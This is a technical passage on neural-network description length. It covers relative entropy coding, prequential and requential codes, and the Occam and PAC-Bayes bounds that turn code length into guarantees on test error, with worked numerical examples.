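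The sender can choose which of the equivalent rescaled networks to send. Rouchouse and colleagues search for the rescaling with the smallest KL divergence, and prove that their algorithm finds the best one for the usual Gaussian priors centered on zero. They tested it on fully connected networks for MNIST and a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with about 5.2 million parameters. The KL divergence typically fell to about a quarter of its original value, and the resulting PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit expected loss in terms of that divergence, fell to about half. Treating all rescaled versions as one object could shorten the description further. They prove that the KL divergence is then never larger than with the best rescaling, because applying the same map to two distributions cannot increase the divergence between them, but nobody can yet compute it for networks of practical size.

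*Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (Beck and Ochs, 2025) applies the same fact about maps to symmetries of the data, such as shifting an image sideways. The map averages a network's outputs over transformed inputs, which produces a network that respects the symmetry. This can bring the posterior closer to the prior, and it can also lower the loss if the labels respect the symmetry. The theorems cover translations and data in which some versions of an input are rarer than others. They don't resolve the objection from Dinh and colleagues, whose rescaling changes the weights but not the inputs.

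Other replies tried to repair the flatness measure. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposed one meant to be unaffected by reparameterization, but *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) still called the general problem unsolved, because rescaling single neurons could change the measures in use. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) also found that the link between flatness and generalization depends on the setting. For two-layer ReLU networks, flatness provably implies generalization in some settings, while in others some of the flattest networks do not generalize. In some of the latter, training methods that seek flat minima still found networks that generalize. In the KL formula, flatness corresponds only to the noise σ_Q.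 The code length also depends on where the weights lie relative to the prior, so a flat minimum can still have a long description.

### From KL divergence to a file

The bits-back argument gives a description length but doesn't produce a compressed file of that length. The receiver can recover the extra bits only by rerunning the training with all the labels, which is impossible if the network is stored without its training data. *Minimal Random Code Learning* (Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato, 2018) describes a way to encode a network in a file of about KL(Q‖P) bits without having to recover any bits afterwards.

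The sender and receiver use a shared random seed to generate the same list of K = 2^KL(Q‖P) weight settings drawn from P. The sender picks one with probability proportional to Q(w)/P(w), which favors settings that suit the trained network, and transmits only its position in the list, using log₂K = KL(Q‖P) bits. The receiver then looks up the weights at that position. This kind of coding is now called relative entropy coding.

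In the example with 1,024 values, one draw in 16 from P lands among the 64 good ones. A position in a list of 16 draws takes 4 bits, which matches the KL divergence, but there is a 36% chance that none of the 16 is good. With 64 draws, the position takes 6 bits and the chance of failure drops to 1.6%. Havasi and colleagues prove more generally that a list somewhat longer than 2^KL(Q‖P) gives nearly the same average results as sampling from Q itself, provided that log(Q/P) is rarely far above its average. In their experiments they used no extra bits and still got good results. They also show that if averaging Q over datasets gives P, no method can use fewer than KL(Q‖P) bits on average over those datasets.

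Each extra bit doubles the length of the list, so the method can't code a whole network at once. Havasi and colleagues split the weights at random into blocks. For LeNet-5 they allowed 20 bits per block, or about a million candidates. After fixing each block, they kept training the remaining blocks, which could then compensate for a poor choice. Their smallest LeNet-5 file has about 12,000 bits, or some 600 blocks. A single list for the whole network would have needed 2^12,000 entries.

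| Network | Version | Size | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 on MNIST | Uncompressed | 1,720 kB | 0.7% |
| | Han and colleagues | 44 kB | 0.8% |
| | Havasi and colleagues, lowest error | 3.03 kB | 0.69% |
| | Havasi and colleagues, smallest file | 1.52 kB | 0.96% |
| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | Uncompressed | 60 MB | 6.5% |
| | Havasi and colleagues, lowest error | 384 kB | 6.57% |
| | Havasi and colleagues, smallest file | 135 kB | 10.0% |

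VGG-16, a larger convolutional network, has about 15 million weights at this size, so the 384 kB file uses 0.2 bits per weight. Random coding accounts for only part of the saving. Havasi and colleagues also forced random groups of weights in the largest layers to share values, which typically improved compression by a factor of about 1.5.

### How the prior sets the length

The KL divergence depends on the prior P as much as on the network. For a weight with mean 0.5 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, it is 2.8 bits under a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the prior's standard deviation is 10, the divergence rises to 5.9 bits, because the prior spreads its probability over many values that never occur. If it is 0.1, the divergence is 18 bits, because 0.5 is far into the prior's tail.

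Hinton and van Camp therefore adjusted the prior during training. They also considered using a mixture of several Gaussians as the prior, which suits a network whose weights cluster around a few values, such as 0 and 1. Each narrow peak then acts like a shared value in a quantization codebook. They did not count the bits needed to send the prior's parameters to the receiver. These bits add little when thousands of weights share a few parameters, but a strict description length has to include them.

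Even a well-fitted prior of this kind can miss patterns. If it treats all weights as independent, it can't use the fact that one layer is an exact copy of another to shorten the description. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* asks whether some prior for transformers could capture every computable pattern. It calls a two-part code universal if its shortest message for any dataset is at most a constant number of bits longer than the shortest message under any other two-part code. The constant may depend on the two codes but not on the data. A universal code needs a class of models that can compute every computable function, and a prior that gives each function at least one description about as long as its shortest program.

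No single transformer qualifies, because it has a fixed number of layers and a limited context. The paper instead proves that some family of codes for transformer encoders approaches the universal length as the limits on time and memory grow. In the construction, the embeddings of extra input tokens store a program, and the other weights act as an interpreter that runs it. A second theorem gives the same guarantee for priors and posteriors made of independent Gaussian mixtures, which ordinary gradient methods can optimize. It requires all layers to share their weights and groups of weights to share a prior. The unused part of the program's storage has a posterior equal to its prior, so it adds nothing to the description length.

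These theorems apply only to discrete inputs and a finite set of labels. They hold only up to the constant, so they mean little for a small dataset. They guarantee short messages at the optimum but don't guarantee good predictions on new data.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, connects program length with weight decay, the standard practice of pushing weights toward zero during training. Hinton and van Camp had already noted that under a fixed Gaussian prior and a fixed precision, the part of the description length that depends on the weights' values is proportional to the sum of their squares. Musat's theorem concerns looped transformers, which apply the same block again and again to a growing context, and whose weights are multiples of a fixed step δ up to a fixed maximum. For such networks,

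min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂K(f).

The minimum runs over all networks that compute the function f exactly, and K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f. The term ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power p, which for p = 2 is the sum of squares. The sign ~ means the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows, so the minimum norm matches K(f) divided by its logarithm, not K(f) as the title suggests.

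The logarithm comes from the positions of the nonzero weights. Each nonzero weight adds at least δᵖ to the norm, so the left-hand side is at least the number N of them. Each value takes a bounded number of bits, but each position takes about log₂N, so roughly N·log₂N bits describe the network. Conversely, the pattern of N nonzero weights in a large sparse matrix can store a program of about that length, which a small circuit reads and runs.

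Networks of realistic size are far from the limit. For a million-bit program, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights, but the matrix in Musat's construction would need about 375,000 because the terms that vanish in the limit are still large.

Musat also shows that we can infer little about typical random networks from the smallest possible norm. If every weight is drawn independently from the same distribution and the network grows without limit, either almost no networks have a small norm or almost none ever produce any output. A prior that favors small weights therefore doesn't necessarily favor short programs.

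Both papers' guarantees concern the best possible weights, which training may not find. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* tested this on parity, the task of telling whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. Starting from weights compiled from a hand-written program, the network had a KL term of about 870 bits and classified every sequence correctly, including those longer than the training examples. Training from random weights with the same objective gave a KL term of 2.8 million bits. That network classified all the training sequences correctly but only 60.4% of the longer ones, barely better than the 56.4% from ordinary training.

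The objective thus favored the general solution by a factor of more than 3,000, but the optimizer did not find it. In a smaller network, one likely cause was that the mixture prior collapsed to a single peak during training and no longer rewarded clustered weights. Codes based on noisy weights have also compressed training labels poorly in larger networks.

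## Coding the training run instead of the weights

Anyone who has the data, starting weights, training algorithm and random seed from a training run can repeat it and get the same network. A sender can therefore transmit the training data and let the receiver train the network. The prequential (short for "predictive sequential") code sends the data piece by piece, coding each piece with the model trained on the earlier pieces. The length of this code has no term for the number of parameters.

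### Sending the labels in blocks

As in the two-part code, Alice has images and labels, and Bob has only the images. They agree on everything that determines the training run, including when it stops. Alice sends the first few labels with a uniform code, which takes log₂10 = 3.32 bits per label for ten classes. Both then train the network on these labels and get identical weights. Alice codes the next labels with the probabilities that this network gives them, Bob decodes them with his copy, and both train again on all the labels sent so far. The total length is

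L_preq = Σ log₂(1/p_{i−1}(y_i|x_i)),

where p_{i−1} is the network trained on the first i − 1 examples. Retraining after every label would take too long, so in practice the labels go out in blocks. Here is an invented run with 8,000 labels:

| Labels sent | Labels the network has trained on | Bits per label | Bits for the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | none (uniform code) | 3.32 | 3,322 |
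| 1,001 to 2,000 | 1,000 | 1.5 | 1,500 |
| 2,001 to 4,000 | 2,000 | 1.0 | 2,000 |
| 4,001 to 8,000 | 4,000 | 0.6 | 2,400 |
| All | | | 9,222 |

In a plot of the loss on new labels against the number of labels sent, each block is a rectangle, and the total length is the area under the curve. Once Bob has all the labels, he can train the final network without receiving any more bits. Sending the labels with the uniform code would have taken 26,575 bits.

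The network codes each label before training on it, so memorizing earlier labels doesn't shorten the message. Random labels from ten equally likely classes take at least 3.32 bits each on average, however well the network fits the earlier ones.

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares this code with the codes that describe weights. Each length in the table is the number of bits needed to send all the training labels, including any information the receiver needs about the network. Rows marked ">" leave out the bits for the labels themselves, so their true totals are higher.

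| Code | MNIST, thousands of bits | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10, thousands of bits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no network | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Weights at 32 bits | > 8,600 | 98.4% | > 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Compressed weights | > 400 | 98.4% | > 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Random subspace | > 9.28 | 90% | > 92.8 | 70% |
| Noisy weights | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

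The prequential code encodes the 60,000 MNIST labels in the number of bits that the uniform code needs for about 1,200 labels. On CIFAR-10, it uses 45,300 bits, about 27% of what it would take to encode random labels for the same images.

The poor result for noisy weights surprised Blier and Ollivier, because training with that method directly minimizes message length. Their text gives 24,100 bits and 95.5% accuracy on MNIST, and 61.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which differ slightly from the values in their table. The networks with the shortest messages were small and predicted badly. One likely cause is that independent Gaussian noise in each weight can be far from the exact Bayesian posterior, because the weights of a network depend on one another. For a given prior, the noisy-weight code is shortest when Q is the exact posterior, and any other Q lengthens the message by its KL divergence from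 that posterior.

### Subtracting the bits for the data

The prequential message describes the data and the network together. To estimate the network's share, researchers commonly subtract the bits that the final network would need to code the same data:

L_preq − Σ log₂(1/p_n(y_i|x_i)),

where p_n is the network trained on all n examples. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the result as the area under the loss curve that lies above the final loss. If the final network in the invented run needs 0.1 bits per training label, or 800 bits in all, the estimate is 9,222 − 800 = 8,422 bits.

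No known message of 8,422 bits lets Bob rebuild that network. If Alice stopped after that many bits, Bob would still lack the last 1,333 labels and could not finish the training. She cannot leave out the 800 bits, because they are not a separate part of the message. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls the subtraction a heuristic and not a valid code.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, derive the estimate from Kolmogorov complexity. Up to a small constant, the shortest program for a network h has length

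K(h) = K(X, h) − K(X|h),

where K(X, h) is the length of the shortest program for the data X and the network together, and K(X|h) is the length of the shortest program for the data when the network is available. The prequential length is an upper limit on K(X, h). An upper limit on K(h) would also require a lower limit on K(X|h), but the final network's code for the data gives another upper limit. If a shorter code for the data exists, the subtraction removes too much, and the estimate can fall below K(h).

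Finzi and colleagues applied the estimate to the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They chose saved copies with about 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. The estimated information grew as

6 × 10⁵ · N^(0.5 ± 0.1),

where N is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size, and its training data with it, thus adds only about 40% to its estimated information.

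The shape of the loss curve explains why the growth is slower than linear. Training loss on text falls roughly as E + B·D^(−β), where D is the number of tokens seen, E is the loss that remains however long training continues, and B and β are fitted constants. The area between this curve and its final height is about

B · β/(1 − β) · D^(1−β).

With β = 0.37, which Finzi and colleagues take from earlier work, the area grows as D^0.63, close to the exponent measured directly. The model learns less from each new token than from the one before, so the total grows more slowly than the data.

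The absolute numbers are less convincing than the trend. If read in bits, the fitted formula gives 19 bits per parameter for a model with a billion parameters, more than the 16 bits usually used to store each weight. For 12 billion parameters it gives 5.5 bits, still more than a 4-bit quantized file. The estimate would fall below the quantized size only at about 20 billion parameters according to the paper's text, or about 30 billion according to a figure caption. Both thresholds are extrapolations beyond the largest Pythia model and depend on an uncertain exponent. Finzi and colleagues also note that they infer low complexity from the loss curve without explaining why the curve has that shape.

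### A theorem about the difference

Yang and colleagues call the same difference the prequential regret and prove that, under one assumption, it does limit a description length. Let T(θ|X) be the distribution of trained weights θ that a training algorithm produces on fixed inputs X when the labels Y vary as they do in the data source. If training is deterministic, then

expected regret ≥ H(θ|X) + expected KL(P‖Q_preq).

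H(θ|X) is the average length of the weights in a code built for T(θ|X). The second term, which is never negative, measures how far the prequential predictions Q_preq are from the true label distribution P. If training is random, bits-back coding recovers the random bits, and the first term becomes the information the weights carry about the labels.

The theorem assumes that the final network gives the training labels at least as much probability as they would get from an observer who knew the inputs, the final weights, the algorithm and the label distribution. Yang and colleagues expect this to hold when the network fits its labels well and many different sets of labels would have led to the same weights. The assumption fails if the network underfits or if its weights almost uniquely identify the labels. Nobody can check it directly for a real network, because that would require knowing the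 result of training on every possible set of labels.

The code for T(θ|X) is also unusual because its decoder already has the distribution of labels for each image. If every image had only one possible label, this decoder could compute the labels and run the deterministic training itself, so H(θ|X) would be zero for any network. The theorem makes the heuristic precise, but it does not provide a short file that an ordinary receiver could decode.

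Yang and colleagues tested whether the regret correlates with the generalization gap. They trained 540 networks on subsets of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying the depth, batch size, weight decay and random seed, and computed the prequential length in up to 40 growing blocks. Among the networks with training accuracy above 85%, the correlation between regret and gap was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in classification error. An earlier estimate of the information in the weights about the training data had a correlation of only 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in error. The correlations between regret and gap also exceeded 0.9 for 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Three of those networks, which had all fitted less than a quarter of their training labels, had negative regret, which can't bound a description length.

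These correlations are weaker evidence for the role of description length than they look, because the prequential length adds up losses on labels the network has not yet seen. The regret per example therefore resembles test loss minus training loss, which is the generalization gap itself. On CIFAR-10, the last block contains about an eighth of the images, and a network trained on all the others codes them. The regret is still useful because it needs no data beyond the training set. For deterministic training, however, the guarantee that Yang and colleagues derive from it is vacuous even at zero regret, because it also counts the bits needed to specify which examples were in the training set.

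### Counting only what carries over to new data

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the final network's loss on new data instead of its loss on the training data:

EDL = L_preq − n · (average test loss of the final network).

Surplus description length, an older measure by Whitney and colleagues, subtracts the lowest expected loss that any network of the same kind could reach. This lowest loss is usually unknown.

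The choice matters most when a network memorizes. Suppose that a network fits 50,000 random labels in ten classes perfectly and keeps giving every class equal probability on images it has not seen:

| Measure | Loss used for the subtraction | Result for memorized random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prequential regret | Final network on the training data | 166,000 bits |
| Excess description length | Final network on new data | 0 bits |
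| Surplus description length | Best possible network on new data | 0 bits |

The regret includes everything the network has stored, while the other two include only what helps with new data. Excess description length can be negative. A real network that memorizes random labels tends to become confident about new images too, so its test loss can end up higher than it was during training. Donoway and colleagues prove that the measure is non-negative on average if no training step is expected to raise the loss on new data. Training far past the best stopping point can violate that condition.

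They developed the measure to tell whether fine-tuning, the further training of a language model on a narrower task, brings out an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one. In one of their toy models, a task consists of separate concepts, and the learner must see every concept before it can generalize. With 100 concepts drawn at random, this takes about 519 examples on average. The information gained per example rises as the learner gets close to having seen every concept, then falls. They associate this pattern with teaching. If the model already has the ability, it might need only an example or two to show which of its known rules applies.

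A single label can provide many bits of information. Suppose that 1,024 rules are equally likely and only one of them predicts "yes" for a certain input. The label "yes" then takes 10 bits to send and identifies the rule. Donoway and colleagues limit the contribution of one example to the logarithm of the number of possible labels, here 1 bit, but this limit holds only on average. Their paper uses deliberately simplified models and leaves tests on real language models to a companion paper.

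### Training a model on its own samples

For a language model, most of a prequential message describes the text and not what the model learned. Qiu and colleagues split the expected length into two sums:

Σ H(X_t) + Σ KL(P\*‖P_t).

Here X_t is the batch of data at step t, H(X_t) is its entropy, P\* is the true distribution of the data, and P_t is the model at step t. The first sum grows even if the model already predicts as well as possible. If the data are random tokens, for example, the message gets longer with every token although there is no pattern to learn. The second sum adds the whole distance between P_t and P\* at every step, although one training step covers only a small part of it.

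Requential coding avoids both charges by changing the data that the model trains on. It uses two models. The student is the one that the message describes. The teacher is usually a copy with the same architecture and starting weights that trains on real data, and only the sender needs it. Each step goes as follows:

1. The student generates a numbered list of possible training batches from its own distribution P_t, using a random seed that the sender and receiver share.
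2. The sender selects one of them by a rule that makes the selected batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution Q_t.
3. The sender transmits the number of the selected batch.
4. The receiver generates that batch from the seed, and both sides train their copies of the student on it.

This method uses relative entropy coding to send training data. Havasi and colleagues used the same technique to pick weights from a shared list. The receiver gets text that the teacher might have generated, not the text it was trained on.

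Suppose a sample is a single token, A or B. The student gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the teacher 0.8 and 0.2. The simplest selection rule goes through the student's proposals in order, accepts every B, and accepts each A with probability 4/9. It accepts half of all proposals, and one in five accepted tokens is a B, which matches the teacher's distribution. The student therefore trains on more Bs than it would produce on its own and moves toward the teacher.

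With a better selection rule, the average message takes at most

KL(Q_t‖P_t) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Q_t‖P_t)) + 5.21 bits.

In the example the divergence is

0.8 · log₂(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 · log₂(0.2/0.1) = 0.064 bits per token.

A batch of 1,000 independent tokens has a divergence of 64 bits, and the formula gives about 81 bits for the whole message. Sending the same tokens directly, with a code based on the student's probabilities, would take 786 bits. If the student and teacher agreed completely, direct coding would still need enough bits to cover the tokens' entropy, while the requential message would need only the few bits of overhead. The overhead hardly matters when a batch contains hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the length of the whole code is then close to the sum of KL(Q_t‖P_t) over all steps.

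Encoding is difficult because the sender has to examine about 2^KL proposals, which for the batch of 1,000 tokens is 2^64, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. Splitting the batch into ten messages of 100 tokens each would reduce the search to about 850 proposals but raise the limit on the total length from 81 to 174 bits. Decoding takes about as much computation as ordinary training, because the receiver generates only the selected batches.

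Qiu and colleagues drew the student's training batches directly from the teacher instead of running the search. The batches have the same distribution either way. They then added up the divergences to get the code length they report. The procedure takes about 2.3 times the computation of an ordinary training run. They prove that a code of about this length exists if the encoder can examine an unlimited number of proposals. For one run with 100 million parameters, they estimate a 99% probability that the actual length would be within 1% of the reported one. A generalization bound requires only that the code exists, but nobody can yet use it to produce small files.

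### Shorter codes for larger models

Qiu and colleagues compared the codes on transformers with 100 million parameters, each trained on 2 billion tokens. The data were web text split into either characters or the usual word pieces, and small grey images with one token per pixel. The requential code used between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as the prequential code. The prequential message was longer than 3.2 billion bits, the size of all the weights at 32 bits each. The requential message stayed below 400 million bits, or 4 bits per weight, though only slightly below for the word pieces. It was also well below the subtraction estimate, which is not a valid code.

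Two changes to the teacher shortened the message further. Averaging the teacher's weights over recent steps removes noise that the student would otherwise have to follow. The sender can also periodically pause the student, reset the teacher to the student's weights, and train the teacher on real data until it regains its earlier loss. The new teacher is usually closer to the student than the old one was. The pauses use extra data and computation but add nothing to the message, since the receiver never needs the teacher.

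Larger models needed fewer bits to reach the same loss. Qiu and colleagues measured the length of the code for each larger model when it reached the final loss of their smallest model. The length fell as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold, and in the largest models it was well below one bit per parameter, the least that quantization can achieve if it keeps every weight. The code describes the training steps, and larger models need fewer steps to reach the target loss because they learn more from each token.

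Ensembles, groups of models that average their predictions, behaved the same way. Qiu and colleagues trained ensembles of one, two, four and eight models with 77 million parameters each. All the members trained on the same selected batches, so a single message described the whole group. The larger ensembles followed the teacher more closely and reached the single model's final loss with fewer bits, although they had up to eight times as many parameters.

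This is the opposite of what Lotfi and colleagues found with random subspaces, where larger networks gave worse guarantees, and it supports their suspicion that better compression would reverse the result. But it doesn't show that large networks are simpler in themselves, because a larger model gives the receiver a more powerful decoder that does more computation. Qiu and colleagues suggest that small models might compress further with equal computation, for example if a larger model coded their training data.

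When the training data grew in proportion to the model, at 20 tokens per parameter, the code got longer, but its length per parameter fell as a power law in model size, excluding the smallest models. This trend, measured with a valid code, is similar to the one the subtraction estimate gave for the Pythia models.

The requential code describes the student exactly, but not the teacher. To describe a language model trained in the ordinary way, the sender has to train a student to imitate it. The student is a lossy copy, so its loss must be reported with the code length. The method also needs the original training run or a new one, while quantization can start from the finished weights.

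The length of a requential code can only grow as training continues. If a model learns something and later forgets it, the bits stay in the message although the final weights no longer contain the information. Requential coding therefore could not show the fall in complexity that DeMoss and colleagues measured when their networks stopped memorizing and began to generalize. A code that removed forgotten information would be shorter, but Qiu and colleagues leave finding one to future work.

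### Learnable structure and apparent randomness

The requential code includes only what the student learns, so its length can also measure how much there is to learn from a dataset. Qiu and colleagues trained models for one pass through 5 billion tokens of several kinds of data. Random strings and endlessly repeated strings gave short codes, images gave longer ones, and text gave the longest. The prequential code gave similar lengths for random strings, images and text, because it also encodes their unpredictable content. A 4-bit file of the weights would have the same size in every case.

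*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls this part of the data its epiplexity, defined as what an observer with limited computation can learn from it. Epiplexity excludes "time-bounded entropy", the content that such an observer cannot predict. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator is almost all time-bounded entropy. Its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, but an observer who cannot find the seed in the time available can only guess each digit, and learns almost nothing from any amount of output.

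Under this definition, a deterministic transformation of the data can also increase what an observer can learn, even though it cannot add information in the classical sense. The order of the data can also matter to a learner with limited time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* reports that its practical estimates differ between data sources and track how well models trained on those sources do on later tasks. Each estimate depends on the observer's computing budget, because a regularity that takes too long to find counts as randomness.

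## From code length to a guarantee on test error

The basic compression bound combines two facts. A network chosen before seeing the data rarely does much better on a large sample than on new examples, and by Kraft's inequality, only a few networks can have short descriptions.

### One network fixed in advance

Let R(h) be the expected loss of a network h on new data and R̂(h) its average loss on n training examples, with every loss between 0 and 1. If h does not depend on the examples, and the examples are independent draws from the same source as the new data, Hoeffding's inequality gives

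Pr[R(h) ≥ R̂(h) + ε] ≤ e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a failure probability δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends such bounds for reporting test results. Each test example is like a biased coin toss that comes up "error" with probability R(h). If a classifier makes 38 errors on 100 test examples, applying the square-root formula in both directions puts the true error rate between 26% and 50% with 90% confidence. With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the term added to the test error is only 0.012.

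The formula doesn't apply to training data, because training chooses the network by looking at the examples. Suppose 1,024 classifiers guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions. On average, one of them gets all ten right. If we then pick that classifier, its error rate on those ten questions is zero, but it will be wrong half the time on new ones. Training also picks a network by its results on the examples, and it searches through far more than 1,024 candidates.

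### Dividing the failure probability among networks

The remedy is to make the inequality hold for all networks at once. Choose a prefix-free code before seeing the data, and let L(h) be the length of the codeword for h. Then give each network its own failure probability, δ · 2^(−L(h)). Putting this in place of δ in the formula for one network changes the logarithm to

ln(1 / (δ · 2^(−L(h)))) = L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ).

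Each network h therefore has a probability of at most δ · 2^(−L(h)) of violating

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The probability that at least one network violates its inequality is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. By Kraft's inequality,

Σ δ · 2^(−L(h)) = δ · Σ 2^(−L(h)) ≤ δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, the inequality thus holds for every network that has a codeword, including the one that training produces, whatever the training method. This result is called the Occam bound.

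If δ = 0.05, the four networks A to D, with codewords of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, have failure probabilities of 0.025, 0.0125, 0.00625 and 0.00625, which add up to 0.05. Networks with longer codewords have smaller failure probabilities, so their bound on the gap is larger. If all N networks have codewords of equal length, L(h) ln 2 is ln N, and the formula becomes the classical bound for a finite set of classifiers.

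The number of weights does not appear in the bound. The proof uses nothing specific to neural networks, so it works for any kind of predictor with a code. *PAC-MDL Bounds* (Blum and Langford, 2003) extends the idea to classifiers that label one given batch of inputs, and shows that any language for describing these classifiers yields a bound. Langford also proves that the Occam bound cannot be improved without extra information.

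### A classifier described in 3,100 bits

The MNIST classifier that Lotfi and colleagues compressed to 0.38 KB shows the size of the guarantee. At 8,192 bits per KB, its description has about 3,113 bits. With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term, or complexity term, is

√((3,113 × 0.693 + 3.0) / 120,000) = √0.0180 = 0.134.

With 95% confidence, the error on new digits is therefore at most 13.4 percentage points above the training error. Guessing gets 90% of the digits wrong, so the bound is far from vacuous. Raising the confidence level by lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million adds less than 0.0004 to the complexity term, because ln(1/δ) is small compared with the 2,158 from the code length.

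The ratio of code length to training examples matters much more. The complexity term grows with the square root of this ratio, so halving the term takes a description a quarter as long or four times as many examples. Even with no training errors, the bound for a ten-class problem is below 90% only if the description uses less than about 2.3 bits per example. The compressed AlexNet uses about 46, with 55 million bits for 1.2 million images. Its complexity term is 4.0, which makes the bound uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1.

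A test set is better for someone who only wants to know the error rate, because it gives a much tighter bound. The Occam bound is interesting because it relates the error on new data to the trained network's code length, and so offers a reason why that error is low.

### Tighter forms for small errors

Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, in which the error rate is near one half and the number of errors in a sample varies most. A classifier with a true error rate of 10% would rarely make no errors in 1,000 examples, so observing none is stronger evidence than the square-root formula suggests. A sharper inequality, which Langford also derives for a single classifier, measures the gap by the KL divergence between two biased coins,

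kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Dividing the failure probability in the same way as before gives, for classification error,

kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) ≤ (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

The limit on R(h) is the largest p that satisfies this inequality when q is the training error. A computer can find it by trial. Since kl(q‖p) is at least 2(p − q)², the result is never worse than the square-root form. For the 3,113-bit description, the two forms give:

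| Training error | Limit from the square-root form | Limit from the KL form |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.4% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 14.4% | 6.3% |
| 4% | 17.4% | 11.5% |
| 10% | 23.4% | 19.9% |
| 50% | 63.4% | 63.2% |

Lotfi and colleagues use a related bound by Olivier Catoni. If B stands for the right-hand side of the KL form, Catoni's bound for a fixed positive number γ is essentially

R(h) ≤ (1 − e^(−γR̂(h) − B)) / (1 − e^(−γ)).

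The best γ gives the same limit as the KL form. Since that γ depends on the training error, Catoni's full theorem adds a small term for choosing it after seeing the data. Lotfi and colleagues published a limit of 11.6% for the MNIST classifier, which is lower than the complexity term of the square-root form alone.

### From one network to a distribution

The Occam bound requires a codeword for each exact network. With continuous weights, any exact setting has probability zero under a Gaussian prior, so its codeword would be infinitely long. Bits-back coding avoids this by describing a distribution Q over good networks. Under a prior P, this description takes KL(Q‖P) bits. PAC-Bayes bounds replace the code length L(h) with this divergence.

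David McAllester proved the first such theorems. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a version that includes a later improvement by Andreas Maurer. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, every distribution Q satisfies

E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[R̂(h)] + √((KL(Q‖P) ln 2 + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n),

where E_Q is the average over networks drawn from Q, and the factor ln 2 is there because KL(Q‖P) is in bits. The version that Lotfi and colleagues quote from McAllester has ln(n/δ) + 2 in place of ln(2√n/δ) and 2n − 1 in place of 2n. For the MNIST classifier, these versions give complexity terms of 0.134 and 0.135.

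The proof replaces the sum over codewords with an average over the prior:

1. For any fixed network, the average of e^(n·kl(R̂(h)‖R(h))) over possible training sets is at most 2√n. Large gaps between training error and true error are rare enough to keep this average small.
2. The same limit holds after averaging over networks drawn from P, because P does not depend on the training set. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds its average by a factor of 1/δ with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average over P for the actual training set is therefore at most 2√n/δ.
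3. Switching from P to another distribution Q has a limited effect. For any function f, the average of f over Q is at most KL(Q‖P) ln 2 plus the logarithm of the average of e^f over P. With f = n·kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)), this gives an average over Q of at most KL(Q‖P) ln 2 + ln(2√n/δ).
4. Because kl is convex, the same limit applies to n times the divergence between the average training error and the average true error. The inequality kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)² then gives the square root.

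Step 3 holds for every Q, so Q can depend on the data in any way. If Q puts all its probability on one network h, the divergence is log₂(1/P(h)), which is the code length. If Q is spread out, the guarantee covers the average error of networks drawn from it, but not the error of the single network at its center, which might be higher or lower.

### What the guarantee requires

The prior, like the code, must not depend on the training data. If an experimenter assigned the one-bit codeword 0 to a network after training it, the complexity term for n = 60,000 would be 0.006, even if the network had memorized random labels and misclassified about 90% of new images. The proof fails in this case because Hoeffding's inequality requires the network and the failure probability to be fixed in advance, but the data determined both.

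A prior can depend on data other than the examples used to compute the bound. Lotfi and colleagues start some of their classifiers from a network trained on a different image collection and describe only the changes. They also split a training set in two, build the prior from the first part and compute the bound on the second. This is valid if n counts only the examples in the second part. In their experiments, the divergence from such a prior was often close to zero, because almost all the learning happened on the first part. The second part then acts as an ordinary test set, and the bound does not explain why what the network learned from the first part generalized.

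The bound can count 60,000 examples as n = 60,000 only if they were sampled independently. If a dataset contained 6,000 different images, each repeated ten times, the correct n would be 6,000, and the MNIST complexity term would rise from 0.13 to 0.42. Langford calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in his results. His example is weather prediction, where observations from well-separated days are only approximately independent. The tokens of a text depend on one another much more strongly, so bounds for language models need a different argument. The new data must also come from the same source as the training data, so the theorem doesn't cover digits in another style of handwriting.

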